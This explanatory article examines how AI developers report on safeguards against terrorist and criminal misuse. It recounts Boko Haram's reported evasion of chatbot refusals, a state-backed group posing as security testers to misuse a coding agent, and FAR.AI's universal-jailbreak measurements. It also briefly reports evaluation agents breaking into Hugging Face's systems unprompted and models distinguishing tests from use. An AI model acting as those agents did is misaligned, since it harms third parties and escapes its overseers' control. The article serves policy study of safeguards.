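# Self-reporting by AI developers on safeguards against misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors

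## What self-reporting on misuse safeguards means

Self-reporting on misuse safeguards means that AI developers tell the public, a government or another body what they do to keep terrorists, criminals and lone attackers from getting harmful help from their models. The main worry is help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Outsiders know about these safeguards mostly from what the developers say, because the developers hold the test results and usage logs and employ the staff who understand them.

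In a typical statement from 2026, OpenAI said that it trains its models to "safely handle dual-use biological requests" (requests whose answers could serve medicine or a weapon), monitors continuously for signs of abuse, and works with experts in biology and biosecurity. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the Financial Times, includes the statement and describes a more specific measure at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is considered safer in those fields. An outsider with an account could partly test this by sending biology questions and comparing the answers. OpenAI's monitoring is harder to test because customers can't see how many accounts it flags or misses, and the statement gives no figure for either.

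### The basic terms

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting under the lawful authority of any state. This definition is close to the one in Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from such actors. Chan's Brookings Institution essay *AI risks from non-state actors* gives individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations as examples.

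A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder for a user to get harmful help from a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run software that blocks suspicious queries, monitor accounts, and operate trusted-access schemes, which give vetted users such as scientists capabilities that the public does not get. Even a weak measure fits this definition, so almost any company can truthfully say that it has safeguards. A self-report is useful when it states how much harder the safeguards make misuse, and for whom.

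A self-report is a developer's statement about its own safeguards, whether in a published document, a filing to a regulator or a reply to a journalist. Verification is any process by which someone other than the developer tests whether a self-report is true. SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, which The Irish Times names among the developers' outside evaluators, help assess what models can do in biology. They verify a claim about a safeguard only when they test the safeguard itself, and even then, if only the developer publishes the result, the public is still reading a self-report.

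A covered developer is a company that falls under a reporting rule or proposal because of its models or size. Coverage usually depends on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), revenue and research spending, so a small firm with a capable model may not be covered.

### Reports that resemble a safeguards report

Developers also report on dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. These reports focus on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a person beyond what other available tools give. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Such a finding gives a company a reason to install a safeguard but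 is not evidence that the safeguard works. System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, usually cover both capabilities and safeguards, and readers can easily let their confidence in one set of results carry over to the other.

Security reports deal with theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model on other machines, away from the developer's account checks and monitoring. Weak security can therefore undo good safeguards. But a company can guard its weights perfectly and still sell a chatbot that helps any subscriber build a bomb.

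An incident report describes something that went wrong on a particular occasion. Unlike a general description of safeguards, it can show how one failed. But a developer can only report the incidents it notices, so a year without reported incidents may mean that the safeguards held or that the developer wasn't monitoring for failures.

### Where non-state misuse begins and ends

Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state for 17 years, is a non-state actor on any reading of the definition. Because the definition includes the word "lawful", this is true however much land its factions hold. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria and published the results in July 2026. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reproduces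 remarks in which she attributes this access to almost a decade of work on the group.

Her interviewees described organised use of AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said that foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and that one session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both of the movement's factions then set up AI units, which held accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up the chain of command and received answers the same way. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the trainers brought laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. A developer looking at such an account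 might see a paying customer in another country who writes competent prompts.

State-backed hackers are a harder case. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged to be backed by the Chinese state, had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests. A unit that acts on a government's orders is outside the definition of a non-state actor, but this group used the same commercial service as other users and met the same refusals and monitoring. Anthropic could attribute the attacks to a state only after an investigation. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, argues that the two domains are not insulated from each other, since models, cloud services and talent move between them. A safeguards report should probably describe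 the defences that GTG-1002 faced, since a criminal would face the same ones, and label the case as state-backed.

A scientist with a legitimate job raises the opposite difficulty. Working at a university or a drug company doesn't give anyone state authority to make weapons, so a virologist who sets out to build one privately becomes a non-state actor. Until then, she looks like the customer developers most want. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes basing trusted access for the sciences on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous materials. That would screen out impostors but do less to stop the rare insider who has passed every check.

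Some attacks involve no misuse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. No user had told them to attack the company. Sanders (2026), a US senator writing to the heads of three AI companies that August, described the event as OpenAI losing control of a model, and wrote separately of what AI might do "in the wrong hands". Refusals and account checks act on customers, and no customer was involved in this attack. The relevant protection is confining the agents, which belongs in a different report.

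### How serious the threat is

Juelich's interviewees said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to refine explosive devices, identify captured military hardware, plan attacks and review them afterwards. One said they had learned from AI which chemicals made an explosion "heavier". Another said the group had learned to send 20 fighters where it once sent 200. When a tool refused a request, trained users rephrased it, asked the foreign trainers for help or switched accounts. They regarded the refusals as manageable. Some said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, though HSToday reports that the group's actual use remains conventional.

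All of this is testimony from people who have left the group. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, whose reporters reviewed the 93-page study, notes that the study contains no forensic evidence or platform records and that Juelich says she cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's operations. She also did not test whether the same tricks work on the latest safeguards.

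The companies' answers, which tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje* relays from the New York Times, are small self-reports. Anthropic said that its models refuse requests about attacks and explosives and that no company can stop every attempt alone. Google said that it had analysed the findings and that Gemini's answers were not specific enough to enable real misuse. Meta said that the research mostly concerned older versions of its models. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply. Google's answer is the most useful because it makes a claim that could be shown to be wrong, but a reader would need the conversations to judge it, and neither Google nor Juelich has published them. Some outside evidence on safeguards in general comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation, which tried potentially dangerous prompts on more than twenty leading models and, according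 to tportal, got a full refusal in only 57 percent of cases.

Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found similar habits among extremists on messaging channels, who swapped prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, DW reported. Boko Haram is probably not alone in its interest in AI, though it may be unusually disciplined in using it.

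The best-known warning about biological weapons is an open letter of 4 June 2026, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) prints in full. Semafor presented it as a joint call by three rivals, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, also signed. The signatories write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedure in the virologists' own specialities, and that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons may erode. They also call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". They ask for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers and keep records. They ask for no new duty on AI developers, and they say that the case for screening does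 not depend on any view of AI. The letter is therefore good evidence of what these executives fear, but it provides little evidence about their own models.

The most careful measurement points the other way, at least for the models it covered. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to leading chatbots as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared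 with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The detailed results are less reassuring than the main result. People with AI did better at cell culture (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), although the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis devised after seeing the results, and estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

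The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the small effect. It reflects how much the models could help beginners, who often received wrong DNA sequences from them and, like the people without AI, rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The trial used models available in summer 2025 (Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3) and added GPT-5 late in the study. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8 and Fable. Hong and colleagues warn against taking their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, and a null result from 2025 doesn't show that a model released in 2026 is safe.

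Newer measurements are slow to arrive, partly for practical reasons. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the Financial Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take costly laboratory experiments, whereas a jump in cyber capability is easy to see. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND added that nobody can run the decisive test, which would require a person to build a bioweapon. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, says scientists have no consensus on the level of risk.

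There are also reasons to expect ordinary terrorists and criminals to adopt AI slowly. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* reports that guns and several types of bomb account for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and groups often prefer such methods because they are dependable. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, complain that terrorism research sometimes falls into technological determinism, portraying extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde examined more than 100 million posts on underground forums. They found that cybercriminals experimented widely with AI but gained little, though coding assistants helped people who already had skills.

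These findings are consistent with Juelich's. Her subjects had trainers, money and a chain of command, and they wanted better versions of weapons they already used. The participants in the laboratory trial were mostly undergraduates working alone at something none of them had done before. Together, the studies make it quite believable that AI gives modest help to organised groups with conventional weapons. Its help to novices with biological weapons is unproven and changes with each generation of models.

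### Why non-state actors get separate treatment

A state that wants a weapon has laboratories, trained staff and sometimes its own AI models, so a refusal from a commercial chatbot does little to hinder it. CSIS describes many terrorist groups as decentralised, factionalised and short of resources, and their members are rarely elite scientists. They compare any new method with familiar ones, such as a car or a rifle. A safeguard that adds a few weeks of failed attempts may be enough to make such a group return to those methods, and the study of cybercrime forums found that safeguards in the major chatbots do limit some harmful uses. The argument is weaker for Boko Haram, where coaching and spare accounts made moderate obstacles tolerable. This suggests that safeguards which judge one conversation at a time will stop amateurs far more reliably than trained units.

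The other reason is political. The United States and China compete over AI and will not readily limit their own use of it, but neither gains when a third party attacks a power grid or releases a pathogen. Chan argues that this shared interest could support common guidelines on what models may output, and that without them attackers will practise "safety arbitrage" by choosing the least restrictive system in either country. Former Boko Haram members have described using American and Chinese chatbots together.

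Zheng Lefeng, another respondent to Chan, doubts that two governments are enough. He argues that states kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by controlling scarce materials, and that AI has no equivalent because models and computing power are spread across civilian companies and are often beyond effective state oversight. If he is right, preventing misuse by non-state actors depends heavily on developers' own safeguards, which governments have to judge largely by what the developers report.

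## What a developer can claim about its safeguards and how it is measured

Developers usually layer several safeguards so that if a request gets past one, another can still stop it. They can make different claims about the same safeguard, from saying that it exists to judging that it makes a model safe enough to release, and these claims need different evidence.

### What each layer stops and misses

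Trained refusals are part of the model, so every product that uses the model has them. They stop people who ask plainly for something harmful, but they are weaker when a request looks innocent, because the model has to infer the user's purpose from the wording. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Knight, Kritz and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should examine the safety of the whole system, not just the model's refusals.

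Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement for an imaginary developer. An input classifier rejects harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output classifier reads the request and answer together and can block the answer. This stops some harmful answers that the model would otherwise have given. Classifiers have more trouble when a user spreads a harmful task over many messages, or when a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same information. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit FAR.AI, advises developers to let filters see the whole conversation and to treat text filters as one defence among several. Making a filter stricter also blocks more legitimate scientists.

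Account monitoring looks for patterns over time. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, a user who keeps making suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then gets a warning, and then loses the account. A human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Bans make trial and error harder, but they are less effective against someone who needs only one or two answers and stops before a pattern appears. They also do little to hinder someone with spare accounts, which Boko Haram's trained users had. A developer also can't see what a banned user does next on a competitor's service.

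Identity checks, which banks and now some AI developers call know-your-customer checks, make a ban harder to evade because the user needs a new identity as well as a new email address. They hinder a lone novice more than an organisation, which can find a respectable intermediary to pass the check for it.

Trusted access uses the same checks to loosen the other layers for approved users, so that a developer can filter the public strictly without cutting off virologists. Besides the risk of a dishonest insider, its weakness is that accounts with fewer restrictions are more valuable to steal. The scheme also fails if outsiders can rebuild the restricted tool. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tested whether AI coding agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

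A second layer of safeguards adds protection only if it stops harmful requests that the first one misses. Suppose that a model's refusals and a separate classifier each stop 90 of every 100 harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, about one request in 100 gets through both, but if the same wording gets past both, ten do. A developer that tests each layer separately and multiplies the failure rates could understate the number of harmful requests that get through by a factor of ten, so at least some tests have to cover the layers together.

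### Existence and coverage

A developer can claim that a safeguard exists, that it covers stated products and users, that it resists attack, that it works in daily operation, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, gives a procedure for supporting such claims. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, documents evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan justify its confidence. UK AISI also recommends that third parties gather or assess some of the evidence, and that developers share the final justification with relevant outsiders and publish a version of it, redacted if necessary.

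The claim that a safeguard exists needs the least evidence. A description of the safeguard and the date it went live are enough, and outsiders can confirm some of this by using the product. UK AISI suggests that the description include system safeguards, which limit what a person with access can get from the model; access safeguards, which keep threat actors out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. It accepts that a developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.

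Coverage means which products, users and kinds of harm a safeguard applies to. Readers cannot infer this from a model's name, because the same model can be run with different safeguards. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, measured the abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. It then measured the safeguards of the same two models as configured for the public. The statement "Opus 4.8 has classifiers" is therefore true of one configuration and false of another. Tests of the public product also reveal little about what trusted-access customers can get.

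A coverage claim also needs a standard that the safeguard could fail to meet. Many usage policies prohibit customers from using a model for malicious cyberattacks, but that rule doesn't set a standard for the product. UK AISI recommends turning it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and specifying which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. Knight and colleagues similarly urge researchers to prioritize tests against clear product safety specifications over tests for abstract social biases or ethical principles, and to make the tests reflect what real attackers might do.

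### Resistance to attack

Developers measure resistance mainly by red teaming, in which people or programs attack the safeguards and the developer records how often they succeed. The most worrying result is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who has one can reuse it for most requests instead of finding a new way past the safeguards each time.

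A favourable red-teaming result is often that no attack succeeded, which is easy to over-interpret. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3 percent. But if the true rate is 0.3 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

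Even this bound assumes that the attempts are independent and that real attackers will make similar ones. A thousand small variations on one idea amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Attackers also learn from their failures and invent new methods, and the sample cannot include a method that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier test results could not have bounded its success rate. A developer that reports a zero should therefore also report how many attempts the testers made, how much the attempts differed, what resources the testers had, and when the testing took place.

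FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is an outside comparison of developers' safeguards. In the week of 13 July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tried 1,500 attacks on each model, of which 1,000 were assembled at random from a stock of accessible techniques and 500 were chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Two screening rounds removed the weak candidates. A remaining attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain.

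The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $58 and $278 each. The expert's attacks produced 385 and 231. Neither search found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak in a particular domain, for an attacker who screens cheaply and pays for full testing only when a candidate looks promising:

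| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

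On these figures, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share first place, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes third and Grok 4.5 last. The $14,200 is the zero-success bound converted into dollars. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues are 95 percent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find one, if one exists. The models' true strengths may differ a great deal even where their cells show the same floor. The techniques can be combined in over 100 million ways, so under a bound of 0.3 percent, some 300,000 combinations could still work.

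I would trust the zeros in biology least.

Automated programs graded the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that the programs had missed 33 percent of the real successes in biology and 11.4 percent in cyber. The misses in biology evidently weren't spread evenly, since the expert's attacks did find ten universal biological jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. If they had been, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would have scored only about 67 percent and would not have counted as universal. Still, because the programs missed more successes in biology, Grok 4.5's clean result there is weaker evidence than a clean result in cyber would have been.

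The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for predicting what a terrorist would pay. They count the price of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out labour and any time lost to bans. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

Timm and colleagues use the same set of attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, now in version 1.0. It requires that no known or readily discoverable attack of the listed types can reliably get usable help from a model in the five domains. Developers may choose their own defences, though FAR.AI recommends using several layers. Passing shows fairly little, because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and Timm and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee a secure model. A failure is more informative, since other companies already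 use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. The standard is useful for self-reports mainly because "met version 1.0 on this date" would mean the same thing whichever company wrote it.

### Daily operation

Tests before release show what a safeguard can do under the testers' conditions. A claim that it works in daily operation needs evidence from real traffic. The easiest such figures for a developer to produce are counts of flagged conversations and banned accounts, but these are almost useless as measures of safety when dangerous conversations are rare.

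Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 10 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the dangerous conversations (its recall) and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It will therefore flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 11,000 marks a dangerous conversation. At five minutes per flag, one person would need more than four working years to review them all.

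If the classifier deteriorates until it catches only one of the ten attackers, the total falls from about 100,009 flags to about 100,001, a change no reader of a report would notice. If the developer instead cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent and still catches nine, the number of flags drops by 90 percent, and the service looks less vigilant even though it is just as good at finding attackers. A count of bans has the same problem if the bans follow from the flags, and it also depends on how strict the developer's rules are and how many people attempt misuse.

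Readers need to know the safeguards' recall, the share of dangerous conversations they catch, but it is hard to estimate from ordinary traffic. This service averages one dangerous conversation in ten million, so a random sample of a million would probably contain none. The developer can get a better estimate by sending realistic test attacks through the live system and counting how many it catches. Clymer and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which a red team keeps attacking throughout the deployment, searches the internet for new methods and can buy them on black markets. A report could then give the catch rate on those attacks, the false-positive rate, and the time between learning of a weakness and fixing it.

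Outsiders also find weaknesses in safeguards, but they need a way to report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, FAR.AI's head, Gleave, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for certain findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In his experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee to act. A company with no reporting route may receive few reports of jailbreaks for that reason alone.

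### Acceptable risk

Claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable requires estimating real-world harm and deciding how much of it to tolerate. Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. If a model is unable to help with an attack, the developer can argue from that inability and needs no special safeguards, but once the model is able to help, the argument has to rest on what the safeguards do.

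Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of a safety case that rests on safeguards. It concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts draw up a set of requests that such a person would need answered, and a red team tries to get the answers. The developer records how long each red-team member spends and how many requests they get answered.

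Account bans would keep interrupting the testers' work, so the developer measures the delay from bans separately. It leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when an account would have been banned, and adds time to their score for each ban. To set the amount of time added, a different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

The results feed into an uplift model, which converts the attacker's lost time into an estimate of harm. It proceeds as follows.

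1. Experts estimate the risk if the assistant did not exist. They need the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), the share of attackers who persist for each length of time (f), and the chance of success after time t without the assistant (p). The risk is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers.
2. They repeat the calculation for an assistant with no safeguards, using tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate how much it raises the chance of success at each point in time.
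3. They delay that improved chance by the time lost to safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time that the red team measured. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later, and some will have given up by then.
4. They subtract the risk in the first step from the risk with safeguards. The difference is the uplift, which the developer compares with a limit.

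(The published formula for a world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip, since the definitions include a separate curve for that case.)

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack. Five give up after 20 days and five after 50. Without the assistant, the first five have no chance of success and the other five have a 1 percent chance each. An unprotected assistant raises these chances to 10 and 20 percent. Safeguards slow everyone down, so that 50 days of work achieve what 20 would have without them, and the chances fall to 2 and 10 percent. The expected number of successful attacks a year is 0.05 without the assistant, 1.5 with an unprotected one and 0.6 with the safeguards. A developer could truthfully report that its safeguards prevent 60 percent of successful attacks, even though releasing the assistant adds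 0.55 a year, which would be appalling if the attacks used biological weapons.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's simplifying assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Another is that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when extremists swap prompts on messaging channels. To account for shared discoveries, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that can repair or restrict its service within one month stays below it. The developer has this much time because the attackers in the example work slowly. Clymer and colleagues leave faster threats, which probably include some cyberattacks, as an open problem.

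The restriction to novices matters just as much, because a developer could publish this safety case in good faith without having shown anything about organised groups such as Boko Haram. Much of the evidence is expert judgement that the requests are representative, the assumptions are cautious and the estimates are sound. Another part of the argument requires the model to behave in tests as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder to rely on, as models more often distinguish tests from use.

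Still, a written argument of this kind lets a critic find the estimate she disagrees with and see how much depends on it, which she can't do if the developer only says that the risk is low. The developer also has to make the limit public. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that limits based on measured effectiveness would make decisions about releasing a model more transparent. Most of that benefit disappears if the developer chooses the limit after seeing the results.

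### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone who runs their own copy avoids the developer's classifiers and account checks, as a thief with stolen weights would, and can also train the model to stop refusing. CAISI (2026) concludes that users who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are.

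GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. It never refused any of ten multi-step tasks that involved building working attacks on software but did not state the malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested a downloaded copy on its own servers, so Z.ai's online service might behave differently. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards.

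Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, came a month later. The two government institutes tested it together before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

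Z.ai could truthfully claim that GLM-5.2 has trained refusals, and CAISI's results would support a claim that they cover overtly malicious cyber requests on unmodified copies. A claim that the refusals resist attack would hold only for attacks made through prompts. CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound on misuse because it did not test copies with the refusals removed. An open-weight developer can report on daily operation only for the service it runs itself. It has no logs from other people's machines, and it can't ban their users or make them install a fix.

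A developer therefore can't rely on removable safeguards to argue that the risk is acceptable. It can argue that the model is not capable enough to matter, ideally with tests on a copy deliberately trained to be dangerous. Or it can argue, as Clymer and colleagues note some do, that open models strengthen society's defences more than they help attackers. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more promising safeguard, because the user has nothing to switch off. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. A developer that filters its data should report how much further training undoes the effect.

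Open-weight models also affect what developers of closed models can claim. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. It warns that today's most advanced cyber capabilities might become available without the same safeguards. In the uplift model, a free alternative without safeguards raises the risk that would exist without the developer's assistant, so the assistant's measured uplift shrinks even though its own safeguards have not improved. A developer that reports low uplift should say which other models it assumed an attacker could already use.

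## The arguments for and against requiring reports

A developer may choose not to measure its safeguards even when it knows how, or may keep the results to itself. Support for requiring developers to measure and report has grown quickly in the United States. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds backing in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Anthropic has itself drafted a federal bill that would require it to publish reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

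The case for a legal duty to report has four premises:

1. Developers know things about their safeguards that governments and the public do not.
2. One weak developer can undo the caution of the others, because attackers pick the easiest model.
3. Markets do not reward safeguards enough.
4. Reports let someone act on a weakness.

If all four are true, a government that leaves reporting to the developers will miss dangerous weaknesses that someone could have fixed.

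### What developers know that others do not

Outsiders can learn a good deal by attacking the public product, as FAR.AI's researchers did when they found dozens of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. But such attacks can't show what share of real attackers a company's monitoring catches, how long the company takes to fix a known weakness, or which customers get looser safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that the public relies on large developers for its understanding of what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. They concede that this may be disturbing, but expect it to continue even if independent testing grows far beyond its present capacity.

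Developers sometimes don't know how well their own safeguards work. A company that has never planted test attacks in its live traffic, for instance, has no reliable figure for the share of attacks it catches. A requirement to report only existing information would therefore yield the most information from the developers that already test the most.

### Whether attackers pick the weakest model

An attacker needs help from only one model. Suppose that three equally capable services have 60, 30 and 10 percent of all users, and that harmful requests succeed 1 percent of the time on the two larger services and 40 percent of the time on the smallest. If attackers are spread across the services in the same proportions as other users, 4.9 percent of their requests succeed. If they all seek out the service with the weakest safeguards, 40 percent succeed. Halving the largest service's failure rate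 lowers the 4.9 percent to 4.6 percent but leaves the 40 percent unchanged. Reducing the smallest service's failure rate to 1 percent lowers both figures to 1 percent.

In this example, the developer with the weakest safeguards matters most whether or not attackers look for the most permissive tool. There is little direct evidence on how many do. The former Boko Haram members had a choice of six companies' tools, but their testimony doesn't show that they settled on the most permissive one.

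*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) indirectly supports requiring reports. Using a finished model costs far less than creating one, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could build it. Models also spread through open release, imitation and theft. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The paper warns that dangerous capabilities could quickly reach criminals and hostile governments, which no regulator can control.

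The premise that attackers will use the least guarded model applies only to models capable enough to help them. A model that answers every question about viruses, but answers wrongly, is of little use to an attacker. If the least guarded of the capable models has open weights, reports from closed developers will not make it any safer. The premise therefore supports requiring reports from many developers more than it supports demanding more from the careful ones.

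### What the market rewards

Most victims of an attack would not be customers of the developer whose model helped the attacker, so the developer would bear only part of the harm. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that the harm might exceed what a developer could pay in compensation, which makes the threat of lawsuits less effective. They also expect competition to push developers to underinvest in safety, especially if companies believe that the winner will take the whole market. Safeguards can also lose sales by blocking legitimate questions, such as a biologist's, which customers notice immediately, while the attacks they prevent go unnoticed.

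Companies have some commercial reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and the demands of business customers. Several added safeguards in 2025, before California's reporting law took effect. But the premise is only that these incentives are insufficient, and the wide gap between developers in FAR.AI's tests suggests that a company can sell a leading model with weak safeguards.

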